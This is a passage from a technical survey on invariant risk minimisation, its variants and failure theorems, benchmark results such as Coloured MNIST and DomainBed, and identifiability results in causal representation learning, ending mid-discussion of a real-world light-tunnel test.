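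So an empty answer means only that the data do not identify any direct cause. But if the test rejects every subset, that is evidence that one of the conditions is false.

Peters and colleagues also prove that ICP can find all the direct causes if the environments are varied enough. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, intervening separately on every variable except the target is sufficient if each is set to a value other than its usual mean. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. But according to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), identifying all the causes is usually impossible without very many environments or further assumptions.

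### The objective of invariant risk minimisation

ICP cannot solve the original example, in which v affects both X₁ and the noise in Y. The regression on X₁ has a weight of 1 in both environments, but its error variance rises from 1 to 4, so ICP rejects X₁ along with every other subset. ICP also needs a list of candidate variables, which images lack because no individual pixel determines whether a picture shows a cow.

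IRM replaces the choice of variables with a learned representation Φ, followed by a final mapping w that turns the representation into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average loss, or risk, in environment e. IRM solves the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible mapping on top of Φ in every training environment e.

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The first line is ordinary training. The constraint also requires w to be the best mapping for each environment separately, whereas ERM only needs a mapping that is best on average. For common losses such as squared error, this means that the expected value of Y given Φ must be the same in all environments. The spread of Y around that value can differ, so IRM can handle noise that changes between environments, which ICP cannot.

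In the example, a representation that keeps both variables violates the constraint, because the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. A representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies it, because the best weight is always 1. So does a representation that discards everything, because the best prediction is 0 in both environments. The first line of the problem is to minimise the total risk, which is 5 for X₁ and 10 for the empty representation, so IRM chooses X₁. No linear mixture that includes X₂ satisfies the constraint.

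The pooled ERM solution has a total risk of only 1.43, so the invariant predictor does much worse on the training data. The invariant predictor is worth using only if the relation between Y and X₂ is likely to change after training.

### From the objective to IRMv1

The IRM problem is hard to solve because it has two levels of optimisation. Checking whether a single representation meets the constraint requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment, and training a neural network makes many thousands of small changes to the representation.

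Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. The distance between w and the best weights for that environment works badly as this penalty. Suppose the representation multiplies X₂ by a small number c, whose correct value is 0. The best weight on X₂ then grows by a factor of 1/c, so the penalty increases without limit as c shrinks towards 0 and drops suddenly when c reaches 0. Training by small steps would therefore move c away from 0.

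They use the gradient of the risk with respect to w instead, which changes smoothly and, for a convex loss, equals zero exactly when w is optimal. There is one more difficulty, which is that multiplying w by 10 and dividing Φ by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the penalty. They remove this freedom by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ produces the prediction directly. The result is IRMv1:

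minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The first term, Rᵉ(Φ), is the ordinary risk. In the second term, w · Φ means multiplying every prediction by w. The gradient measures how the risk in environment e changes as w moves slightly away from 1. The gradient is zero if rescaling the predictions would not help in that environment. Squaring it prevents a positive gradient in one environment from cancelling a negative one in another. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

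The regression example shows why the square matters. For the pooled ERM predictor, the gradient is 0.61 when v = 1 and −0.61 when v = 4, so scaling the predictions down slightly would reduce the risk in the first environment, and scaling them up slightly would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, where the risk is already at its minimum. But their squares add up to 0.75, which makes the IRMv1 objective 1.43 + 0.75λ. For the predictor that uses only X₁, both gradients are zero and the objective is 5, so it beats the pooled predictor only if λ is greater than about 4.8. Even then, the predictor that minimises the objective puts a little weight on X₂, which disappears only as λ grows without limit.

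IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all predictions by one number would help, whereas the original constraint covers every possible change to the final mapping. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examine the resulting failures. IRMv1 is still the usual practical form of IRM. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification.

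Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all the environments their theory allows, provided the training environments are numerous and different enough. With d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, the theorem requires roughly d − r + d/r environments. For 10 inputs and 5 combinations, that is about seven. They call this pessimistic because two environments are often enough in practice, as in the regression example. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, so the theorem does not cover neural networks.

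"Invariant Risk Minimization" extends the regression example in simulations that replace X₁ and X₂ with groups of 10 variables each. Some versions also add hidden common causes or scramble the inputs so that no single input is a cause. With three environments, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight versions. ICP rarely relied on non-causal variables, but it also rejected most of the true causes.

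### Coloured MNIST

The best-known experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers flip the correct answer at random for 25 per cent of the images. A model that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

They then colour each digit red or green according to the flipped answer. The colour matches the answer for 80 per cent of images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment. The causal structure is the same as in the regression example, with shape as X₁, the answer as Y and colour as X₂. A model that used only colour would be right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test.

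The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it came within about 6 points of a model trained without colour. No one specified that colour was the misleading feature. The only indication was that colour matched the answer 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other.

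The experiment suits IRM because there is only one spurious feature, its reliability differs between the training environments, and the relation between shape and answer is exactly the same in all of them. The results also vary between runs. When Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), IRM's test accuracy averaged 62.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 9.6, compared with 2.5 in the original.

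### A game between environments

Ahuja and colleagues avoid the two-level problem by giving each environment its own classifier. The model applies all these classifiers to a shared representation and averages their outputs. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the risk of the averaged prediction in that classifier's environment. In game theory terms, the environments are players, and a Nash equilibrium is a point at which no player can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier.

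They prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose there are two environments and that, in one of them, a mapping w′ would do better than the average. That environment could change its own classifier to 2w′ minus the other classifier, which would make the average w′, so the original point was not an equilibrium. The argument requires that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. This is true of linear classifiers and many nonlinear ones, so the result covers a wider range of final mappings than IRMv1 does.

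Training the classifiers in turn is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In the experiments, the model alternated between relying on colour and ignoring it, because the classifier from the environment with the stronger colour link pushed the average towards colour and the other classifier pushed it back. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when the accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at a plot, because the model relied less on colour when its accuracy was low. The result therefore depends partly on the stopping rule, which rests on the assumption that the less accurate state is the better one.

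On Coloured MNIST, the better of their two versions reached 59.9 per cent in the test, slightly below IRM, but with a standard deviation of only 2.7. On a similar data set of clothing pictures, the best version scored 70.2 per cent, compared with 55.3 for IRM.

### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. Its main method, V-REx, penalises differences in risk between the environments:

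minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

where m is the number of environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0, this is ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be nearly equal. On Coloured MNIST, a model that uses only colour is wrong 20 per cent of the time in one training environment and 10 per cent in the other, while a model that uses only shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both. A strong penalty therefore favours shape, even though it makes the model less accurate in both environments. V-REx reached 68.7 per cent in the test, about the same as IRM. Some of the results in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test environment, which makes them look better than they should.

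V-REx can choose the wrong predictor if the target is noisier in some environments than in others. In the regression example, predicting Y from X₁ gives risks of 1 and 4, so V-REx penalises the causal predictor heavily. The only linear predictor with equal risks predicts that Y equals X₂, which gives a risk of 1 in both environments. With a strong enough penalty, V-REx would therefore rely entirely on X₂, the variable it should ignore. Experiments in the V-REx paper confirm that it does poorly on tasks of this type and that IRM does better.

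V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the inputs are distributed differently across environments, for instance when some digits are more common in one environment than in another. It beat IRM on versions of Coloured MNIST with such imbalances. In a search over 340 combinations of settings for each level of imbalance, IRM never beat chance when the imbalance was severe. V-REx did, but with only 2 to 24 per cent of the combinations, depending on the type of imbalance, so it was also hard to tune.

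### Applying the invariance test to the T-Maze

For an agent, different policies in the same task can serve as the environments. The following illustration uses the maze from Suau and colleagues but is not a published result.

Suppose one set of episodes comes from the optimal policy in the T-Maze and another from a policy that ignores the signal and picks a goal at random. The table shows the expected reward on reaching the green goal, excluding the penalty of 0.1 per step, if green and purple signals are equally common.

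| What the representation keeps | Optimal policy | Policy that ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | +1 | 0 |
| Location and a green signal | +1 | +1 |
| Location and a purple signal | Never occurs | −1 |

Location alone fails the invariance test because the expected reward at the same goal changes from +1 to 0. The signal alone and the empty set also fail, because the average reward drops from +1 to 0. Location and signal together pass, so ICP would return both, the same two variables that make up the minimal Markov representation. Dividing the data by policy is valid because the policy is chosen before the reward is received, but dividing the episodes into successes and failures would not be.

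The second policy doesn't have to be random. If a policy reaches the correct goal with probability q, whichever signal it receives, the expected reward at the green goal is 2q − 1. Two policies with success rates of 90 and 80 per cent would give 0.8 and 0.6, and with enough data the test would detect the difference. Coloured MNIST is similar, with a spurious link that is strong in both environments but stronger in one.

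However, the optimal policy never brings the agent to the green goal after a purple signal, or to the purple goal after a green one, so the two policies cannot be compared for these combinations. The value of −1 comes entirely from the other policy, and the test relies on the assumption that it would also hold under the optimal one. This is true by design in the T-Maze, but an engineer who had only the data could not check it.

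The comparison is therefore informative only if at least one policy makes mistakes or explores. If both policies always reach the correct goal, even by different routes, the expected reward at the green goal is +1 in both environments, and location alone passes the invariance test. The empty set also passes, so ICP returns no variables.

Once such data are available, ERM may be enough. Location and signal together predict the reward exactly under every policy, so a network trained on the pooled data should keep using the signal. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about any problem in which some predictor has zero error everywhere. This is consistent with the success of the DQN agents that kept their early exploration data in a large replay buffer. In the regression example, however, X₂ improves predictions even when X₁ is available and the data come from both environments, so more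 data of the same kind would not stop ERM from using X₂.

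## Theorems and benchmark results on when invariant risk minimisation fails

Coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature, but camera images and sensor readings may contain hundreds. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many environments IRM needs in such cases.

### How many environments are enough

In their model, each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The invariant features z_c have mean yμ_c, the spurious features z_e have mean yμ_e, and both have normally distributed noise. Only μ_e and the amount of noise in the spurious features differ between environments. The learner sees an observation x = f(z_c, z_e), which mixes the two groups without losing information. It also has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective.

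Suppose f is linear and there are d_e spurious features. Leaving aside coincidences, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e environments or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk, so IRM selects it.

For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means when y = +1 are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature alone is more reliable in one environment than in the other, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so the sum passes the IRM test.

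Suppose the data also contain one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, which gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time in every environment. A predictor that combines it with the sum is right 99 per cent of the time in training but 7 per cent of the time in an environment where the spurious means are (−2, −1). The sum alone is right 98 per cent of the time in training, more often than the invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors like this, which ignore the invariant features, can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than predictors that use only the invariant features.

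The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires about seven environments when 5 of 10 inputs are invariant. Under the new result, the minimum is six.

A third environment with means (2, 2) would show that the sum in the example varies between environments, because the sum's mean would be 4 there instead of 3. An environment with means (3, 0) would not show this, because the sum's mean would still be 3. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by γ, roughly the largest difference between environments in a spurious feature's mean. In one version of their linear model, the amount of data needed from each environment is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts that amount to a quarter.

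Even with a large γ, the environments must differ along every spurious direction. The differences between E averages can cover at most E − 1 directions, so covering d_e directions takes more than d_e environments. The original count is therefore still a minimum.

### A predictor that behaves well only near the training data

Images are nonlinear functions of the features behind them, and for nonlinear f Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more damaging result. They construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere:

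1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features, as ERM would.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1, a typical point lies about 10 units from its average. Balls of radius 14 leave out at most about four training points in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is almost zero. A data set of ordinary size would probably contain no point that reveals the problem.

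In a test environment far from all the balls, almost every point falls outside them and the predictor matches ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong at least about 97 per cent of the time.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalty barely detects it, but not that training a neural network would ever produce one. Kamath and colleagues also point out, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. It would not work on Coloured MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training environments, so there is no empty region where the predictor could behave differently.

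Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage over ERM in the nonlinear case, since ERM would do just as well if the training environments covered all the possibilities. But training data can contain every combination of features without containing every strength of correlation. Coloured MNIST is such a case, and IRM did much better than ERM on it.

### A two-bit example in which IRMv1 does worse than ERM

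Invariant risk minimisation can also fail when environments overlap. Kamath and colleagues reduce Coloured MNIST to two inputs, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour, which are each +1 or −1, like the target Y. In their example, X₁ equals Y 90 per cent of the time in every environment. X₂ equals Y 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

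The table shows the exact solutions with unlimited data. The loss is half the squared error, and reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction.

| Method | Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM problem | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

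IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is twice that of the true invariant predictor. This solution satisfies the IRMv1 constraint because rescaling all its predictions by one number would not reduce the loss in either environment. When the inputs agree, its prediction of 0.96 is too high, since the average of Y is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, its prediction of 0.29 is too low, since the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling the predictions up would increase the first error and reduce the second, and the two effects cancel in both environments. The original IRM constraint applies to each case separately, so this predictor violates it.

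Adding more environments does not solve the problem if X₂ is wrong less than 28 per cent of the time in each, because IRMv1 still chooses the same predictor. With only one spurious feature here, two environments would be enough under the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but their model assumes normally distributed features.

All three predictors take their sign from X₁, so they classify 90 per cent of cases correctly in every environment. The failure affects only their confidence, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not detect it.

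When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the exact solution predicts that IRMv1 does worse. The failure was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Even the original IRM problem can have the wrong solution if there are several invariant predictors. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, a predictor based on one variable has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while a predictor based on another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ differs between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

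### Strong penalties and small samples

People usually raise λ to bring IRMv1 closer to a strict constraint. In the two-bit example, raising λ makes the result steadily worse because the model relies more on colour as λ increases.

Large networks can also reduce the penalty without learning anything invariant. If a network memorises every training example, including the mislabelled ones, its training loss under squared error is zero in every environment, and so is the gradient in the penalty, whatever features the network uses.

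Small samples cause the opposite problem if λ is large. Suppose the shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time in each of three environments, while the colour is wrong 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. With unlimited data and unlimited λ, IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed each error rate by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After that change, no useful predictor met the constraint exactly, and the solution was to predict zero for every input. λ therefore has to be large enough to enforce invariance but not so large that it penalises sampling noise, and the right value depends on the amount of data.

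Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, report that IRMv1 generalised much worse when each environment had little data, even with more environments than spurious features. The penalty was close to zero in these cases, so a low penalty is poor evidence that training has worked.

Zhou and colleagues identify computing time as a further limit. They construct problems with only two environments in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant combination of variables from a reasonable amount of data. They prove that no efficient algorithm could do so if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. They give reasons for this assumption but do not derive it from a standard conjecture. The spurious variable in these problems is easy to detect, and the difficulty is finding one predictive combination among many variables. Any method that had to predict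 without the spurious variable would face the same search, so the result is not specific to IRM.

### An alternative penalty

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the two-bit failure to the form of the IRMv1 constraint. Let o be the model's prediction. For squared error, the gradient in environment e is zero when

Eₑ[oY] = Eₑ[o²],

where Eₑ is the average over that environment. The problem is that both sides can change from one environment to the next. For the faulty predictor in the two-bit example, they equal 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second. The constraint holds in each, but nothing is the same in both.

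Their alternative, MRI, requires the average prediction for each label value to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that Eₑ[oY] be the same. In the two-bit example, a linear predictor can satisfy this only by ignoring X₂. The best such predictor is 0.8X₁, which is the correct answer and gives Eₑ[oY] = 0.64 in both environments.

Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the spurious features in linear problems if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. Unlike the theorem for IRM, theirs does not require normally distributed features. But MRI requires the distributions of the label and the invariant features to be the same in every environment. This is not true of the regression example that originally motivated IRM, in which X₁ causes Y and the noise variance v rises from 1 to 4. The average of X₁Y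 also rises from 1 to 4, so the causal predictor violates the MRI-v1 constraint, and the best linear predictor that satisfies it is zero for every input.

The table shows Huh and Baidya's test results for two versions of Coloured MNIST. In the second version, shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time, while colour matches it 100 and 80 per cent of the time in the two training environments but only 10 per cent in the test environment. The augmented Lagrangian method enforces a constraint during optimisation without needing an extremely large penalty.

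| Method | Loss, original version | Accuracy, original version | Loss, second version | Accuracy, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10% | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 23% | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66% | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, ordinary penalty | 0.66 | 63% | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 65% | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM trained with uninformative colours | 0.58 | 74% | 0.24 | 94% |

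A model that always gives both answers a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 had often collapsed to this useless solution. Better optimisation raised its accuracy to the level of MRI-v1, so much of its poor accuracy here came from the training procedure. MRI-v1 still had the lower loss, which matters if the user relies on the predicted probabilities. It also had an accuracy of 86 per cent, compared with 77 for IRMv1, on a new set of images in which the orientation of a coarse pattern was invariant and that of a fine pattern was spurious.

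### Choosing a model without test data

IRMv1 with the ordinary penalty scored 23 per cent in this comparison, although Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9 per cent with the same kind of penalty on the same task. Differences in tuning may explain much of the gap. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky's team chose IRM's settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment. Someone preparing a model for conditions nobody has seen yet doesn't have that information.

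Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who wrote the IRM paper, soon raised this objection. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule needs an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments, which is the same difficulty the method is supposed to solve.

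They built DomainBed, a set of software for comparing methods under identical conditions, and trained 45,900 networks with it. The first version covered nine methods, including ERM and IRM, and seven image data sets. It used three rules for choosing among 20 random settings per method:

- pick the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments;
- leave out each training environment in turn and pick the settings that do best on the missing one;
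- pick the model with the best accuracy on data from the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include for reference but do not consider a valid benchmark.

The table shows average test accuracy in per cent. Each environment served in turn as the test environment, so the Coloured MNIST figures are not comparable with those above.

| Data and method | Held-out training data | Left-out training environment | Test environment |
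|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Coloured MNIST, IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| All seven data sets, ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| All seven data sets, IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

IRM had a clear advantage on Coloured MNIST only when settings were chosen using the test environment. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments favours models that use colour, because colour helps on any data that resemble the training data. Holding out a whole training environment for validation leaves only one for training on this data set, so IRM has no other environment to compare it with.

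No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that ERM did better than in earlier studies because they used a larger network, altered the training images at random and tuned it carefully. They add that other methods might overtake ERM if given similar care.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that most of these data sets don't contain the unstable correlations that IRM was designed to detect. In every DomainBed data set except Coloured MNIST, the environments differ in things like drawing style or camera location, which probably carry no information about how an image relates to its label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons. Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 clearly beat ERM on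 VLCS and Terra Incognita, two of the natural data sets, whose environments overlap too little for either method.

The fairest test of this reply keeps the task fixed and changes only how the data are divided into environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues that did this with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text. It helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, as expected if the reply is right.

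The new experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also support the reply. They use book reviews, news articles and film plots, and create a spurious correlation in each in three ways: the label produces the misleading feature, a hidden cause influences both, or the selection of examples links them. In most of these set-ups, the misleading feature agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and never in the test. IRM beat ERM in the test in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ERM on data like the training data. Its advantage in the test tended to grow as the training environments became more different, and disappeared when they were identical.

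In a further experiment, a classifier had to distinguish between two professions using real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. The training environments matched the usual gender pattern 99 and 80 per cent of the time, and the test data reversed it. Averaged over 10 pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43 per cent with ERM to 79 per cent with IRM. IRM helped more when the two professions had similar descriptions, because gender was then a relatively useful clue and ERM did worst.

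The gains were smaller when the misleading feature also carried some real meaning. On film reviews with actors' names added, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy only from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent. A penalty ten times larger made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4 per cent.

The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so these experiments avoid the problem of large networks memorising their training data. The researchers also knew which correlation to vary. They needed gender labels to build the biography environments, and anyone with those labels could instead balance the training data directly. They did not compare IRM with methods that use such labels.

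The reply therefore explains why IRM shows little advantage on many natural data sets, but it doesn't answer the other objections. The two-bit example contains the kind of shift IRM is designed for, and IRMv1 still fails. Coloured MNIST also contains this kind of shift, but IRM's advantage there disappeared in DomainBed when nobody could use the test environment to choose the settings. A designer who trains an agent in a simulator can at least create environments that differ in a suspected spurious feature, which is harder to do with data someone else collected.

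## What has been proved about learning causal variables and about robust agents

Causal representation learning aims to recover more than the stable features that invariant risk minimisation is designed to find. In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues set out a programme in which a learner would recover each causal variable as a separate feature, along with the mechanisms that connect the variables, and then predict what happens when a mechanism changes. They expected most changes in the world to affect only a few mechanisms at a time. If a robot's representation has one number for a lamp's brightness and another for a blind's position, a new bulb should affect only the part of the robot's model that concerns the lamp.

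The plan works only if the data determine the causal variables. Theorists have partly answered whether the data do this and whether agents need such variables at all.

### Why unlabelled images do not determine the causal variables

Suppose each picture x of a room depends on the lamp's brightness z₁ and the blind's position z₂, so that x = f(z₁, z₂) for some unknown nonlinear function f. Different settings give different pictures. Suppose also that z₁ and z₂ are independent and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other numbers:

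- u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2;
- u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same normal distribution, and another function g(u₁, u₂) produces exactly the same pictures. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which pair is the real one, however many pictures it has. This matters because u₁ and u₂ each mix the lamp with the blind, so a new bulb changes both.

The example doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If the factors have other continuous distributions, one can transform each into a normal variable, mix the two as above, and then reverse the transformations. The unknown function can include all these steps because it can have almost any shape. A linear function could not include them all, which is why independent component analysis, an older technique, can separate linear mixtures of non-normal signals. Locatello and colleagues proved a general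 version of the negative result in 2019.

Real causal variables usually also influence one another. Even a learner that has found the right two variables cannot generally determine from their joint distribution which one causes the other.

### What restores identifiability

Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them up to harmless relabelling or rescaling. Several kinds of extra information can make them identifiable.

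A second environment rules out the false pair in the example. Suppose the lamp's variance is 4 there instead of 1, and nothing else changes. Then z₁ and z₂ are still independent, but u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6. A learner that assumes independent factors in both environments would therefore reject u₁ and u₂.

The order of the pictures can also help to tell the true pair of variables from the false one. If the lamp's brightness tends to persist from one picture to the next and the blind's position does not, u₁ helps to predict the next value of u₂, whereas z₁ does not help to predict the next value of z₂. But if both persist equally, the false pair fits as well as the true one. The order alone also helps less when the true variables influence one another, because they then help to predict each other too.

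Another approach uses several sensors. A light meter that responds only to the lamp shares just that one factor with the camera, so a learner can look for what their readings have in common.

Finally, the information may come from interventions on the system. An agent's own actions are interventions, so this kind of information is the most relevant to sequential decision-making.

### A theorem for image sequences with known interventions

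Lippe, Magliacane and Löwe (2022), in *CITRIS*, present a method for sequences of images in which the learner knows which variables somebody intervened on at each step. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the data consist of images xᵗ and labels Iᵗ, where each label has one entry per causal variable. The entry is 1 if somebody intervened on that variable and 0 otherwise. The main assumptions are:

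- the next value of each variable depends only on the current values of the variables and on whether somebody intervenes on it;
- the rules for this do not change over time;
- no variable affects another within a single time step;
- the images contain enough information to determine the variables;
- the labels are correct, and interventions on different variables do not always coincide.

The next values are then independent of one another once the current values and the interventions are known. In symbols, with zᵢ for the i-th causal variable,

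P(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵗ⁺¹) = Πᵢ P(zᵢᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵢᵗ⁺¹).

CITRIS trains an encoder whose outputs satisfy this equation and retain enough information to reconstruct the images. It assigns each output to either one causal variable or a leftover group.

The room shows why this works. Suppose the lamp and the blind persist equally and each changes by random noise of variance 1 at every step. Without interventions, u₁ and u₂ satisfy the equation just as z₁ and z₂ do. Now suppose somebody sometimes adjusts the lamp, which raises the variance of its noise to 4. At those steps, the changes in u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6, so the false pair violates the equation while the true pair still satisfies it.

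If somebody always adjusted the lamp and the blind together, with the same effect on each, both variances would be 4, the correlation would again be 0, and the false pair would pass. In the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the corresponding condition for this family of methods is that, for any two variables, there must be interventions on exactly one of them.

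The theorem guarantees only that CITRIS identifies the parts of each variable that the interventions affect, which Lippe and colleagues call minimal causal variables. If the lamp also has a colour that drifts on its own and nobody ever changes it, the theorem does not guarantee that CITRIS will assign the colour to the lamp. The colour is still in the representation, because the images can't be reconstructed without it, but it may be in the leftover group.

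The assumption about time steps is also restrictive. If the camera takes one picture a second, a flicked switch and the light it turns on will fall within the same step. *Causal Machine Learning* notes that CITRIS fails to find the causal graph in such cases. A later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a step, but it requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes.

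### Learning from actions without labels

An agent usually knows what action it took but not which variables the action affected. BISCUIT, a 2023 method from the same research group, is meant for this situation. It assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when it does not. It also assumes that no two variables have the same pattern of interactions. If the same actions always affected both the lamp and the blind, the agent could not separate them.

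The survey gives the minimum number of actions for n variables as ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. A counting argument explains the formula. With m actions, each variable has a list of m entries showing whether each action affects it, so there are 2ᵐ possible lists. A list with identical entries is useless because the mechanism never changes. A list and its opposite count as one because the learner doesn't know which of the two mechanisms is the interaction. That leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 usable lists, so four actions can distinguish at most seven variables and 11 actions can distinguish at most 1,023.

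This is a small number of actions, but the agent has to try them. An agent that has settled on one action in each situation may no longer produce the patterns the theorem requires, much as the trained T-Maze agents stopped producing evidence that the signal mattered.

### A test on a real optical system

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on computer-generated images of three-dimensional scenes, where it recovered the causal variables better than earlier methods. But most researchers have evaluated new methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions.

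*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a physical device instead. The device, a "light tunnel", has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarising filters that can rotate sit between them, and other sensors measure the light and the filters' angles. The five causal variables are the three LED settings and the two angles. The researchers controlled all five, so they knew the true values.

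They tested three methods, training each five times on real data and on images and measurements from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

Contrastive CRL learns from several environments, each with an intervention on one variable. On 60,000 simulated images, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true variables. On real images from a light tunnel, this fell to 0.29, and its causal graph was very different each time. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since the method assumes that the same settings always produce exactly the same image. In the real tunnel, the LEDs flicker and the camera adds noise.

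The second method, multiview CRL, extracts the information that different sensors share. It recovered the LED settings from the camera and the light sensors but failed to recover the angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly. The image encoder had not learned to detect the angles. Results were about the same on simulated data.

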